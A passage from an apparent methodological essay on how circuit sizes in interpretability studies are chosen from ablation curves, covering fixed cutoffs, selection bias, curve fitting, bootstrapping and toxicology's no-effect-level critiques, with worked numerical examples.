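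| Kim and colleagues | "a complete restoration of the original model's performance" | The full model | No numerical level |

### The running example under different cutoffs

The full model in the running example has an accuracy of 0.960, so a cutoff of 90% of full accuracy requires an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.960 = 0.864. For several rules, the table shows the first passing size and the size at and above which every tested circuit passes.

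| Rule | Accuracy required | First passing size | Passing from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of full accuracy | 0.768 | 15 | 15 |
| 90% of full accuracy | 0.864 | 20 | 40 |
| Drop of at most 0.05 | 0.910 | 60 | 60 |
| 95% of full accuracy | 0.912 | 60 | 60 |
| 97% of full accuracy | 0.931 | 90 | 90 |
| Peak accuracy | 0.960 | 144 | 144 |

The same data therefore give a circuit of 15 heads at an 80% cutoff or 60 heads at a 95% cutoff. The peak rule gives the whole model because the curve never stops rising. Someone looking for an elbow, the point where the curve bends, would probably pick 20 heads. The 90% cutoff corresponds to an F of only 0.79.

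With a 90% cutoff, the curve passes at 20 heads, fails at 30 and passes again at 40. A paper could report either 20 or 40 as the "smallest sufficient circuit". If the dip at 30 is real, reporting 20 is fair, because the claim is only about those 20 heads and can hold even if a set of 30 does worse. But if the dip is due to chance, the pass at 20 may be too.

A difference of two correct answers can change the reported circuit size. A circuit needs 173 correct answers out of 200 to reach the cutoff of 0.864. The 20-head circuit has 174 and the 30-head circuit has 171, so two fewer correct answers at 20 heads would move the first passing size to 40. The cutoff also depends on the full model's score. If the full model had answered 190 prompts correctly instead of 192, the cutoff would be 0.855, the 30-head circuit would just pass, and both columns of the table would give 20.

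### Why the first passing size tends to be too small

A circuit with a true accuracy of 0.85 is below the 0.864 cutoff, but with 200 prompts it has a 32% chance (from the binomial distribution) of getting at least 173 right, which is enough to pass. When it passes, its measured accuracy averages 0.878, almost three percentage points above its true accuracy. A paper that reports this score along with the circuit's size overstates how accurate the circuit is.

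The problem gets worse as the researcher tests more sizes. Suppose the true curve is flat at 0.85 across five consecutive sizes, and the researcher scores each circuit on its own 200 prompts. The probability that at least one of them passes is 1 − (1 − 0.32)⁵, or about 85%, so the researcher will usually report a circuit whose true score is below the cutoff. The rule is less likely to skip a circuit that meets the cutoff, because that circuit has only one chance to fail, while each inadequate circuit before it has a separate chance to pass by luck. A finer grid adds more of these chances, so the reported size tends to fall.

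With 800 prompts, a circuit with a true accuracy of 0.85 passes 13% of the time. At least one of the five still passes about half the time.

These figures change when all sizes share the same prompts, as they normally do. If the five circuits got exactly the same prompts right, they would all pass or fail together, and the probability of a false pass would be 32% however many sizes the researcher tested. Real curves fall between this case and independent errors. The probability is about 66% if the errors at different sizes have a correlation of 0.5, and about 46% if the correlation is 0.9.

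However, the "passing from here on" rule protects less when the circuit sizes are tested on the same prompts. It guards against a single lucky point, but easy prompts can raise a whole stretch of the curve above the cutoff.

The running example shows how much the answer can vary even without any inadequate circuits at the start. Suppose the accuracies in its table are the true ones and the cutoff is exactly 0.864, so that 20 is the correct first passing size. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times with fresh prompts at every size, the rule would give 20 heads in about 63% of repeats, 30 heads in 14% and 40 heads in 20%, with 15 or 60 in most of the rest. Using 800 prompts would raise the share of correct answers only to 69%. The true accuracy at 20 heads is 0.006 above the cutoff, so the researcher would need about 8,500 prompts for that circuit to pass 95% of the time.

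### Flat curves and coarse grids

An error in accuracy turns into an error in circuit size, and the conversion depends on the slope of the curve:

error in size ≈ error in accuracy / slope

In the running example, accuracy rises by 0.018 per head between 10 and 20 heads, so the standard error of 0.028 at 15 heads amounts to less than two heads. Accuracy rises by only 0.0012 per head between 40 and 90 heads, so the standard error of 0.018 at 60 heads amounts to 15 heads. The same calculation near 90 heads gives about 43 heads. A strict cutoff therefore produces a much less certain size than a lenient one, even though the accuracies are more precise near the top of the curve.

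The grid also makes the answer unstable, because the answer has to be one of the tested sizes. With a cutoff of 95% of full accuracy, the rule gives 60 heads, although a straight line between the points at 40 and 60 would cross the cutoff at 51. Small changes in the cutoff either leave the answer unchanged or make it jump. Raising the cutoff from 95% to 96% leaves the answer at 60, but raising it to 97% moves the answer to 90. In grids for edges, each size is often several times the last, so a single step can multiply the reported size.

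Gao and colleagues use bisection instead of a grid. They test a size in the middle of the range, keep the half that should contain the crossing, and repeat until they find the number of nodes that exactly meets the target loss. They note that this number sometimes differs substantially from the one their pruning method produced. Before scoring a circuit, they also adjust the scale and offset of its logits because pruned models are often badly calibrated, though they are unsure whether this is justified in general. Loss depends on the exact probabilities, so this adjustment can affect which circuits reach 0.15. Applying the same adjustment to both logits would not change accuracy on a two-choice task.

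Bisection works well if the curve only rises, but if the curve dips, the result depends on where the search starts. If accuracy in the running example follows straight lines between the tested sizes, a search upwards from zero would first meet the 0.864 cutoff at 20 heads, while bisection starting from the range 0 to 144 would end at 33. Each step of bisection also relies on noisy scores, so an early mistake can send the search to the wrong part of the curve.

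### Circuit Condensation: one cutoff applied to 96 runs

Senthil Kumar applied a single cutoff to a large number of circuits and scored them on unseen data, which shows unusually clearly how the rule behaves. Unlike most discovery methods, which leave the model's weights unchanged, condensation retrains the model so that a behaviour needs fewer edges. In each round, the program ranks the remaining edges, ablates the lowest 30%, and trains a small set of added weights to make the pruned model's outputs match the original's. It keeps the cut if task accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full graph's and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

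The experiment covered four tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, completing Python documentation, and induction (continuing a repeated pattern of words). It used eight models, from GPT-2 small to models with about 4 billion parameters. Three seeds for each of the 32 task-model pairs gave 96 runs. The circuits belong to the retrained models, although these models chose the same answer as the originals on a median of 96.5% of test prompts.

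The main comparison is with EAP-IG circuits in the original (frozen) model. For each method, Senthil Kumar selected the smallest circuit within 0.05 of that method's own full-graph accuracy. With the median taken over seeds, the condensed circuit was smaller in 30 of the 32 pairs. The geometric mean reduction was 8.1 times, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 13.7. The arithmetic mean of the same ratios is 29.6 because a few runs had very large reductions, up to 316 times.

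Comparing each method with its own full graph could favour condensation, because if retraining damaged the full graph, the cutoff would fall and smaller circuits would pass. Senthil Kumar checked for this by using the original model's accuracy minus 0.05 as the cutoff for the condensed circuits. All 96 still passed on the validation prompts, so a lowered cutoff doesn't explain the result.

#### The repeat at 90%

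With a cutoff of 90% of full accuracy, the reported reduction is 5.2 times. It would be easy to conclude that relaxing the cutoff reduces the advantage from 8.1 to 5.2, but the two figures differ in other ways:

- The 8.1 is a geometric mean over runs, and the 5.2 is a median.
- The 8.1 compares condensed circuits with EAP-IG alone. The 5.2 compares them with the smallest circuit found by any of several frozen methods, which is a harder test at any cutoff. In 78 of the 96 runs, the smallest frozen circuit came from condensation's own search procedure with the retraining switched off.

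The search for condensed circuits also aimed at the 0.05 limit, so it may have stopped before reaching the smallest circuits that the 90% rule would allow. The number of runs in which the condensed circuit was smaller is a better guide to whether the cutoff matters. That number was 88 of 96 under both rules, and the counts for each task also matched. The direction of the result therefore seems robust to the cutoff, but these figures don't show how the size of the advantage depends on it.

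#### How the circuits did on unseen prompts

Runs made a median of 32 decisions about whether to accept a circuit, and at most 52, all using the same 2,000 validation prompts, so inadequate circuits had many chances to pass by luck. To measure the effect, Senthil Kumar kept a sealed test set of 1,000 prompts for each pair and scored only the final circuits on it. Of the 96 circuits, 91 were still within the 0.05 tolerance, and the other five missed it by a median of 0.009. At an accuracy of 0.95, the standard error with 1,000 prompts is 0.007, so sampling error could easily explain misses of this size.

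This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the simple rule is safe with 200 prompts. The search used ten times as many validation prompts, which makes the standard error about a third as large. It also required a lower confidence bound, not just measured accuracy, to clear the limit. On agreement and documentation, the perplexity check often ended the pruning while accuracy was still well above the cutoff. Accuracy set the stopping point on induction and IOI, where 43 of 48 circuits passed. All five misses were on induction.

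#### How stable the sizes were

The circuits' accuracy was more reproducible than their size. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a coarser graph with each attention layer as one component, Senthil Kumar reran 23 task-model pairs with the same program and seed. Most reruns gave exactly the same number of edges, but the IOI circuit in Qwen3-4B went from 18 edges to 67 at a similar accuracy, so the stopping point can change a lot even under identical settings.

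Changing the seed had a similar effect in the main experiment. The IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-3B ranged from 8 to 267 edges, with a median of 10, although induction in Gemma-3-1B took 3 edges with every seed. A paper based on only one seed could have reported any of these sizes for Llama, and the accuracy would not have shown that the size was unusual.

A circuit that passes may also not be the smallest one that would. For 19 of the smallest circuits, Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the edges. In 11 cases no smaller subset met the tolerance, but one 12-edge circuit contained a 3-edge subset that did. This probably happened because the accuracy curve was flat, and a fixed schedule of cuts can stop too early on a flat curve. Some of the smaller subsets may have passed by luck, since the search scored 5,952 subsets on samples of only 200 prompts.

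### What fixing the cutoff in advance achieves

A fixed cutoff is easy for any reader to check against a table of results, and it allows comparisons between methods that produce very different circuits. Fixing it before seeing the curve also removes the temptation to choose a cutoff that gives a favorable result. In the running example, a researcher who chose the cutoff afterwards could report anything from 15 to 90 heads and describe each choice as standard. Senthil Kumar set the tolerance before the main experiments began, so the objection that it was picked to make the method look good doesn't apply.

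Comparisons also remain useful despite some of the rule's faults. If two methods are tested with the same cutoff, prompts and grid, luck tends to make both sets of circuits look too small, and part of the error cancels in the ratio of their sizes. Less of it cancels if one method tests many more candidates or has a flatter curve than the other. A comparison across a range of cutoffs, like the one by Gao and colleagues, is stronger because it shows whether the ranking reverses at any of them.

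Announcing the cutoff in advance doesn't reduce the effect of chance on whether a circuit passes. With a cutoff of 0.864, a circuit with a true accuracy of 0.85 has a 32% probability of passing no matter when the researcher chose the cutoff. Announcing it doesn't justify the level either. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, a drop of 0.05 is about a tenth of the typical model's margin over guessing on IOI but almost a fifth on agreement, where the models do much worse. The researcher also remains free to choose the ablation rule, which accounted for far more of the variation in circuit size than the threshold did in Mahale's experiment.

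Reporting only the first passing size also discards most of the measurements. A second model's curve could match the running example up to 20 heads, then stay at 0.87 until the last few heads bring it up to 0.96. At a cutoff of 90%, both models have a 20-head circuit, but another 40 heads would recover two thirds of the remaining loss in the first model and none of it in the second.

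## Fitting a curve and estimating the size from it

A researcher can fit a smooth function to the whole ablation curve and calculate where it crosses the cutoff, instead of looking for the first point above it. All ten points then influence the estimate, so one that is high by chance matters less. The estimate can also fall between the tested sizes, and the fit gives an interval for the size itself. But the researcher has to assume a shape for the curve, and in the running example much of the apparent precision comes from that assumption.

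### The four-parameter curve

A common choice is

accuracy(k) = c + (a − c) / (1 + (k50/k)^h)

The floor, c, is the accuracy with every head ablated. The ceiling, a, is the level that the curve approaches as k grows. The midpoint, k50, is the number of heads at which accuracy is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. The slope, h, controls how abruptly accuracy rises. For accuracy to go from 10% to 90% of the rise, k has to increase 81-fold if h = 1 but only threefold if h = 4.

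The floor and ceiling come from psychophysics, which measures how well people detect things like faint lights and sounds. In a two-choice test, people who perceive nothing still answer correctly half the time, and people who perceive the stimulus clearly occasionally make mistakes, called lapses, such as pressing the wrong button. Psychophysicists therefore fit curves that run from the guessing rate to a ceiling slightly below 1. For a circuit, the empty circuit's score estimates the floor and the full model's score estimates the ceiling. Measuring the floor is better than assuming it is 0.50, because an ablated model that tends to output the wrong name can score lower.

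Rearranging the formula gives the size at which the curve reaches a cutoff T:

k = k50 × ((T − c) / (a − T))^(1/h)

### Fitting the running example

Fixing the floor at 0.50 and the ceiling at 0.96 leaves k50 and h to estimate. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed numbers of correct answers most probable. If the circuit of size k gets y of n prompts right and the curve predicts an accuracy of p, that size contributes

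y ln(p) + (n − y) ln(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood. A program adds up the contributions and searches for the k50 and h that maximise the total. Here it finds k50 = 11.64 and h = 1.69. With a cutoff of 90% of full accuracy, or 0.864, the curve crosses at 11.64 × (0.364/0.096)^(1/1.69), which is about 26 heads.

| Cutoff (share of full accuracy) | First passing size | Fitted size | Upper limit, 200 prompts | Upper limit, 800 prompts |
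|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 90% | 20 | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 52 | 46 |

The upper limits are one-sided 95% limits, so if the assumptions hold, a limit calculated this way is at or above the true crossing in about 95% of experiments. The calculation uses the logarithm of the size because the errors are closer to symmetric on that scale. At the 90% cutoff, the standard error of the logarithm is 0.091 with 200 prompts, so the limit is 25.6 × e^(1.645 × 0.091), or about 30 heads. Toxicologists find a benchmark dose in much the same way, by fitting a curve and calculating where it reaches a chosen effect.

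The fitted sizes are the same for 200 and 800 prompts because the proportions are the same, and only the limits change. The fit also removes the jump from 20 heads to 60 when the cutoff rises from 90% to 95%.

### Where the precision comes from

A researcher who relied on the upper limit with 200 prompts would report that 30 heads are enough. But the 30-head circuit in the experiment had a measured accuracy of 0.855, below the cutoff of 0.864. The fitted curve puts its accuracy at 0.883 because the points on either side pull the curve up. That estimate is reasonable if the dip at 30 heads is due to chance, but too high if the dip is real.

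The narrow limits result partly from the assumed shape. The curve has only two free parameters, so the points at 10 and 60 heads help determine its value at 26, a size no one tested. The measured accuracy at 20 heads has a 95% interval from 0.823 to 0.917, which is much too wide to locate a crossing to within a few heads.

The limits also treat the ceiling as known, although it is estimated from 200 prompts. If the program estimates the ceiling along with the other parameters, and the cutoff changes with it, the fitted size stays at 26 but the upper limit rises from 30 to about 34. Ignoring lapses and fixing the ceiling at 1 is worse. It would raise the fitted size from 26 heads to 30 at the 90% cutoff and from 42 to 48 at the 95% cutoff, because the curve would have to keep rising where the data level off.

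### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as k grows, so the curve need not be S-shaped. It finds the non-decreasing sequence of accuracies that best fits the data. The procedure goes through the sizes from smallest to largest, and whenever a circuit has a lower accuracy than the previous one, it replaces both values with their average, weighted by the number of prompts. If that average is lower than the value before it, the procedure includes that value in the average too.

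In the running example, the only violation is between 20 and 30 heads. Together, those two circuits answer 345 of 400 prompts correctly, so both get a value of 0.8625. This is just below the cutoff of 0.864, so the smallest tested size that passes is 40 heads. With the 80% and 95% cutoffs, the smallest passing sizes remain 15 and 60 heads.

The estimate of 40 heads is more cautious than the first passing size of 20, but no more stable. One more correct answer at either 20 or 30 heads would raise the pooled accuracy to 0.865 and lower the estimate to 20. Isotonic regression also gives no information about sizes between those tested. A straight line between the values at 30 and 40 would cross the cutoff at about 30.5 heads, but drawing that line requires another assumption about the curve's shape.

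Even the assumption that accuracy never falls as circuits get larger may be wrong. If the dip at 30 heads is real, pooling lowers the score of a good 20-head circuit because the 30-head circuit is less accurate.

### An interval from resampling whole prompts

The limits in the table assume that errors at different sizes are independent, which they usually aren't when all sizes share the same prompts. If the errors at every pair of sizes had a correlation of 0.5, the upper limit at the 90% cutoff would rise from 30 to about 34 heads, even with the ceiling and cutoff held fixed. Bootstrapping whole prompts accounts for this correlation. For each draw, the researcher recalculates the floor, ceiling and cutoff, refits the curve and records the size at which it crosses the cutoff. After a few thousand draws, the 95th percentile of the recorded sizes is the one-sided upper limit.

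For a claim about a wider task, each draw should consist of whole templates. If a refitted curve never reaches the cutoff, as can happen with a fixed cutoff, the program should record a size larger than the full model, because discarding that draw would make the upper limit too low.

The same procedure works with isotonic regression, although the limit can then only be one of the tested sizes. Isotonic regression makes the procedure less reliable where the true curve is nearly flat, because small changes in the resampled data alter which sizes the regression pools. With either method, the interval leaves out variation from circuit discovery, because the ranking of heads stays fixed.

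### Checking the shape

Plotting the curve over the data may reveal a poor fit, and the deviance gives a numerical test. The deviance is twice the difference between the highest possible log-likelihood, which a curve through every point would achieve, and the log-likelihood of the fitted curve. The running example has nine sizes above zero and two fitted parameters, so the deviance would average about 7 if the curve's shape were right and the points were independent.

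With 200 prompts the deviance is 6.5, which gives no sign of a poor fit. With 800 prompts and the same proportions it is 25.9, which would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 experiments if the curve were correct. The points at 20 and 30 heads contribute about three fifths of this deviance. The extra prompts narrow the interval and lower its upper limit from 30 heads to 28, but the new limit is not a more precise estimate because the same data show that the curve is wrong.

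This test also assumes that the points are independent, so its result is only approximate when they share prompts. Comparing the two circuits prompt by prompt tests the dip directly. With 200 prompts, the 30-head circuit has a net loss of three correct answers, which can't be statistically significant. Even if it lost three and gained none, three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. With 800 prompts, the net loss is 12. The dip is almost certainly real if the circuit lost 12 and gained none, but it could easily be chance if the circuit lost 106 and gained 94.

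Another check is to fit the curve at some points and then predict others. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on four language models judging whether statements were true. They altered the activity of one or two important neurons by varying amounts and measured how much other components, such as individual neurons in later layers, then contributed to the answer. They fitted straight lines to the results at three strengths, then used the unchanged lines to predict the results at two intermediate strengths. The median prediction error was within 9% of a component's response range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

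As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, this success doesn't rule out other smooth curves, since the new strengths lay between ones already used. The response also levelled off at strengths beyond the fitted range, so extending the lines would have given wrong predictions. A similar test for an ablation curve would be to leave out each circuit size in turn and predict its accuracy from the others. Predictions near the cutoff are more useful than one at 90 heads, where almost any curve will predict accuracy well.

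### Averaging over several shapes

When several shapes fit about equally well, choosing one makes the result look more certain than it is. Model averaging fits them all and weights each by how well it fits, usually with a penalty for extra parameters. One common weight is proportional to e^(−AIC/2), where AIC is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood.

Psychophysicists often use the Weibull curve as an alternative shape:

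accuracy(k) = c + (a − c) × (1 − e^(−(k/s)^b))

Here s sets the scale and b sets the slope. With the same floor and ceiling as before, the Weibull curve crosses the running example's 90% cutoff at about 28.5 heads. Its deviance with 200 prompts is 11.3. Both curves have two free parameters, so their AICs differ by as much as their deviances do, which is 4.9. This gives weights of 92% for the original curve and 8% for the Weibull. Averaging the two sizes with these weights gives 25.9 heads, almost the same as before.

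To get an interval, the researcher can refit both curves and recalculate their weights in every bootstrap draw. The interval then reflects uncertainty about the choice between the curves, but not the possibility that both are wrong. With 800 prompts, the original curve gets practically all the weight even though it fails the deviance test, because the Weibull fits even worse. Both curves are smooth and rising, so neither can reproduce a plateau or dip between 20 and 40 heads. Averaging helps only if the candidate curves behave differently around the cutoff.

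### Curves that a smooth fit describes badly

Some behaviours collapse after the removal of a few heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measures induction in models with about a billion parameters. In OLMo 1B, ablating two heads left about 5% of the original induction score. In Pythia 1B, ablating three heads left 6%, six left 1% and eleven left none. If no tested size falls within the collapse, the data place only a lower bound on the slope, and the estimate of h can grow without limit. In that case, it is more honest to report the two tested sizes on either side of the jump.

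These experiments tested necessity, not sufficiency, because the rest of the model stayed intact.

At the other extreme, a curve may be flat. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies image generators in which some tokens, called sinks, attract a large share of the attention. The researchers weakened this attention at five strengths, up to complete removal. At every strength, the 95% interval for the change in how well the images matched their prompts included zero. A curve-fitting program might still return a midpoint for such data, but it would be meaningless.

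Neither kind of fit works well for a curve that rises and then falls, like the image classifier's in *Certified Circuits*. The four-parameter curve cannot represent a peak, and isotonic regression flattens the peak by averaging it with the lower values that follow. If the full model's accuracy is the reference, such a curve may cross the cutoff more than once.

Backup components can produce late jumps in the curve. On IOI, GPT-2 small has three main name-mover heads and eight documented backups that compensate when the main ones are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the main heads and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Single-head ablation is therefore a poor way to find the backups. It identified them with an AUC of 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

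Suppose two heads can do the same essential job. Ablating either one alone does little damage, so both get a low rank. As the researcher adds heads to the circuit, accuracy stays low until the first of the two is added, then jumps, and hardly changes when the second is added. A smooth curve spreads the jump over neighbouring circuit sizes, so it may predict good performance for a circuit that contains neither head.

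The ranking may also change with k. Some methods rank the remaining components again after each cut, and others search separately for a circuit of each size. With separate searches, a 30-head circuit may not contain the 20-head one, so there's less reason to expect accuracy to rise steadily between them. A fitted curve then describes how the search method performs at different sizes, and its crossing at 26 heads doesn't identify any particular 26 heads. Even with a fixed ranking, the researcher should build and test the 26-head circuit before claiming it works.

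### Weakening a fixed set of heads

In toxicology, a higher dose is more of the same substance, whereas going from 20 heads to 30 adds ten different components, which may do different jobs. What several studies from 2026 call dose-response curves are closer to the toxicological kind, because they vary how strongly a fixed set of components is ablated, from 0% (unchanged) to 100% (completely ablated).

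Gong and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the three main name movers in steps of a quarter. They measured the average logit difference and the size of the backups' outputs relative to normal.

| Reduction in the main name movers' outputs | Logit difference | Backups' output, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 |
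| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 |

Complete removal reduced the logit difference by only 9%, because the backups compensated for much of the loss. The backups' output grew by 0.036 to 0.039 at each step. When Gong and colleagues instead removed the three heads one at a time, starting with the most important, the backups' output grew by 0.031, 0.051 and 0.068. Removing one more head therefore did not have the same effect on the rest of the model each time.

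Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that become active after damage, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the undamaged model, so weakening the signal reduces their opposition in proportion. The nearly equal steps fit the second account better than a switch that turns on at a threshold, but averaging over prompts could hide thresholds that differ between prompts.

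Graded interventions can also strengthen a component. Floro and Benedetto (2026, *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*) studied heads that help a model connect a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, with an associated group. In each of eight models, they selected two or three heads and scaled the part of each head's output that depended on this connection from zero to three times its normal strength. Removing that part reduced the measured effect of the association on the model's answer by 9% to 23%. The effect rose in all eight models as the strength increased from zero to normal.

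The models differed above normal strength. In Mistral-7B Instruct, the effect was 8% above its normal level at double strength and 9% above at triple strength. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, it was 2% above normal at double strength but 2% below at triple strength. A single rising curve would fit Mistral reasonably well but wouldn't capture Llama's fall between double and triple strength. Floro and Benedetto suggest that some of Llama's signal takes routes their method missed, but they didn't test this.

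Neither experiment estimates how many heads are enough, because both leave the rest of the model running. A graded test of sufficiency would keep the circuit at full strength and gradually weaken everything else. In the running example, the researcher could keep the top 40 heads and reduce the outputs of the other 104 in steps. At full ablation, accuracy would fall to the 0.890 already measured. The intermediate points would show whether accuracy falls steadily or only near the end, but each circuit size would need its own curve.

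The meaning of full strength also depends on the ablation rule. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) tested optimal ablation, which uses the best constant replacement. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, it did 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Ahmad and colleagues show that zero ablation removes different amounts of the relevant signal on different prompts, and can overshoot. Fitted midpoints and slopes are therefore comparable only between curves that use the same ablation rule.

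## No-effect levels: what toxicology tried and what transfers

Toxicologists also have to reduce a curve to one number, a dose to treat as harmless. Their traditional method set that dose higher when the experiment was smaller, and regulators have spent decades moving away from it. No published circuit study appears to use toxicology's methods by name, but some ablation studies use reasoning much like the old method's.

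To apply these methods to circuits, treat the number of heads ablated as the dose and lost accuracy as the harm.

| Toxicology | Ablation curve |
|---|---|
| Control group | Full model |
| Dose | Heads ablated (144 − k in the running example) |
| Harm | Lost accuracy |
| Higher safe dose | Smaller sufficient circuit |
| Lower limit on the safe dose | Upper limit on circuit size |

For instance, a 60-head circuit corresponds to a dose of 84 ablated heads. The incentives also match, because a manufacturer would like the safe dose to be high and a researcher would like the circuit to be small.

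### How toxicologists find a no-effect level

The traditional summary is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Ecotoxicologists, who study effects on wildlife, usually work with concentrations and report a no-observed-effect concentration, or NOEC. The procedure is much the same for both:

1. Give several groups of animals different doses, and give a control group none.
2. Measure the effect in every group.
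3. Test whether each dosed group did significantly worse than the control group.
4. Report the highest tested dose with no significant harm.

If even the lowest dose does significant harm, assessors may start from that dose and add a larger safety margin. If no dose does significant harm, they start from the highest dose tested. They then divide the starting dose by a safety factor, often 100, to set an allowable daily intake for people.

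Testing many doses separately at the 5% level makes it likely that some harmless dose will look harmful by chance. Dunnett's test compares every dose with the same control group and requires stronger evidence for each difference, so that the chance of any false alarm stays at 5%. Williams's test assumes that harm never decreases as the dose rises. It averages neighbouring groups that break this pattern, then tests from the highest dose down until a difference is not significant. The extra assumption makes it better at detecting small effects. *What Level of Effect Is a No Observed Effect?* (Crane and Newman, 2000) used Williams's test when the response changed steadily with concentration and Dunnett's test otherwise.

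In the running example, a simple test of the circuit of size k against the full model is

z = (p_full − p_k) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

where p̄ is the average of the two accuracies. The loss is significant at the one-sided 5% level if z exceeds 1.645. This version treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts.

| Heads kept | Loss of accuracy | z with 200 prompts | z with 800 prompts |
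|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.010 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.030 | 1.32 | 2.63 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 2.66 | 5.32 |

All the smaller circuits fail with either number of prompts. The smallest circuit with no detectable loss therefore has 60 heads when tested on 200 prompts and 90 heads when tested on 800. These results would not change under Dunnett's test, which would raise the critical value to about 2.42 for nine comparisons, or under Williams's test, which would set it below 1.8.

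### Crump's objections

The best-known critique is by Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned. The most serious objection is that smaller experiments tend to give higher "safe" doses. Suppose the average liver fat is 15.1 g in control rats and 18.4 g in treated rats, with a standard deviation of 10 g in each group. With 100 rats per group, the difference is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant. With 25 rats per group, it is only 1.2 standard errors, so the same dose could pass as harmless. This penalises companies that run large studies. Crump notes that regulators had to set minimum sample sizes, and that many studies then used exactly the minimum.

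The running example behaves the same way. With only 50 prompts and roughly the same proportions correct, the 40-head circuit would pass. With 2,400 prompts, even the 90-head circuit would fail, leaving only the full model. More data would eventually bring the first passing size to the right answer for its cutoff. But the no-effect size has no cutoff, so if every head contributes something, it keeps growing as data is added until it includes the whole model.

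One problem is that the test limits how often a harmless ablation looks harmful, but not how often a harmful one goes undetected. If the 60-head circuit truly loses three percentage points of accuracy, the test has a 37% chance of detecting the loss with 200 prompts and an 84% chance with 800. Crane and Newman point out that this is the wrong priority for safety decisions, where missing a problem is usually the worse error. It is also the wrong priority for a sufficiency claim, because the researcher benefits when the test finds no loss.

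Crump also objected that a no-effect level has to be one of the tested doses. He imagines a company whose two-year animal study shows a smooth trend in weight loss, with a significant effect at the lowest dose. The regulator rules that the study did not establish a no-effect level, so the company pays for another two-year study at lower doses, which confirms the curve the first study had already shown. For circuits, the equivalent of a new study is adding a few more sizes to the grid, which takes much less work. But the answer is still limited to sizes on the grid, so in the running example it can't fall between 60 and 90 heads.

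The last of these objections is that the method ignores the slope. In another of Crump's invented examples, one substance has a steep dose-response curve and another a nearly flat one. The steep curve suggests that harm disappears quickly as the dose falls, yet its no-effect level is lower because the effect at one middle dose was just large enough to be significant. Similarly, two circuits could have the same no-effect size of 60 heads, but if the ranking were slightly wrong, a circuit on a plateau would lose little while one at the edge of a steep drop could lose a lot.

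### How much harm occurs at a "no-effect" level

The NOAEL is better described as a dose at which a particular experiment failed to detect an effect than as a dose without effects. Slob, a leading advocate of curve fitting in toxicology, has called the latter reading a prominent misconception. The UK Committee on Toxicity (COT), which advises on chemicals in food, repeats this point in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026).

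The undetected effects can be substantial. According to *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10% for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an animal has a tumour, and 5% for continuous measurements, such as organ weight.

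In ecotoxicology, Crane and Newman found that the average effect at the no-observed-effect concentration (NOEC) ranged from about 10% to 34% across different kinds of long-term test. Individual results varied more, from 3% to 38% in 13 data sets on fish growth.

They also show how much the NOEC depends on the choice of test, using a well-known data set on fathead minnows. Williams's test gave a NOEC of 128, where a fitted curve put the death rate at 19%. Dunnett's test gave 256, where the curve put it at 34%. The less powerful Wilcoxon test found no significant effect even at 512, where the curve put it at 51%.

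More and colleagues suggest a simple check on a NOAEL: calculate an upper confidence limit for the effect at that dose, which shows how large an effect could have gone undetected. In the running example with 200 prompts, the 60-head circuit has a measured loss of 3.0 points and a one-sided 95% upper limit of 6.7 points. For the 90-head circuit with 800 prompts, the upper limit is 2.7 points. Reporting these limits would be far more informative than reporting "no significant loss" in both cases.

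### Non-significant losses in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026) used this kind of reasoning in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, and included controls that most toxicity tests lack. The study examined whether some of the 324 attention heads in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity of genes in individual cells, encode how genes regulate one another.

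Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory relationships, then zeroed the top ones. The score was an AUROC (0.5 is chance) that measured how well attention between genes predicted which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses one of them, across 280 such experiments.

| Heads ablated | AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | – |
| Top 5 | 0.704 | 0.24 |
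| Top 10 | 0.704 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 | 0.10 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 | below 0.00000001 |

According to the abstract, ablating the regulatory heads "produces no degradation". The four non-significant p-values alone show only that the study detected none. They are also a poor guide to the size of any effect, since they range from 0.10 to 0.94 while the scores differ by 0.003.

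Ablating random heads caused a clearly significant drop of 0.007, which makes the conclusion more credible because it shows that the experiment could detect small losses. The drop of 0.003 after ablating the top 50 heads is only 1.5% of the model's margin over guessing. A confidence interval for that drop would have supported the conclusion directly.

Kendiukhov also checked that the ablations had altered the model's internal activity. Ablating the top-ranked heads changed the output logits 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads, so the lack of effect on the AUROC wasn't due to a broken intervention. Two other interventions, replacing the heads' attention with a uniform pattern and switching off MLP layers, also left the AUROC almost unchanged.

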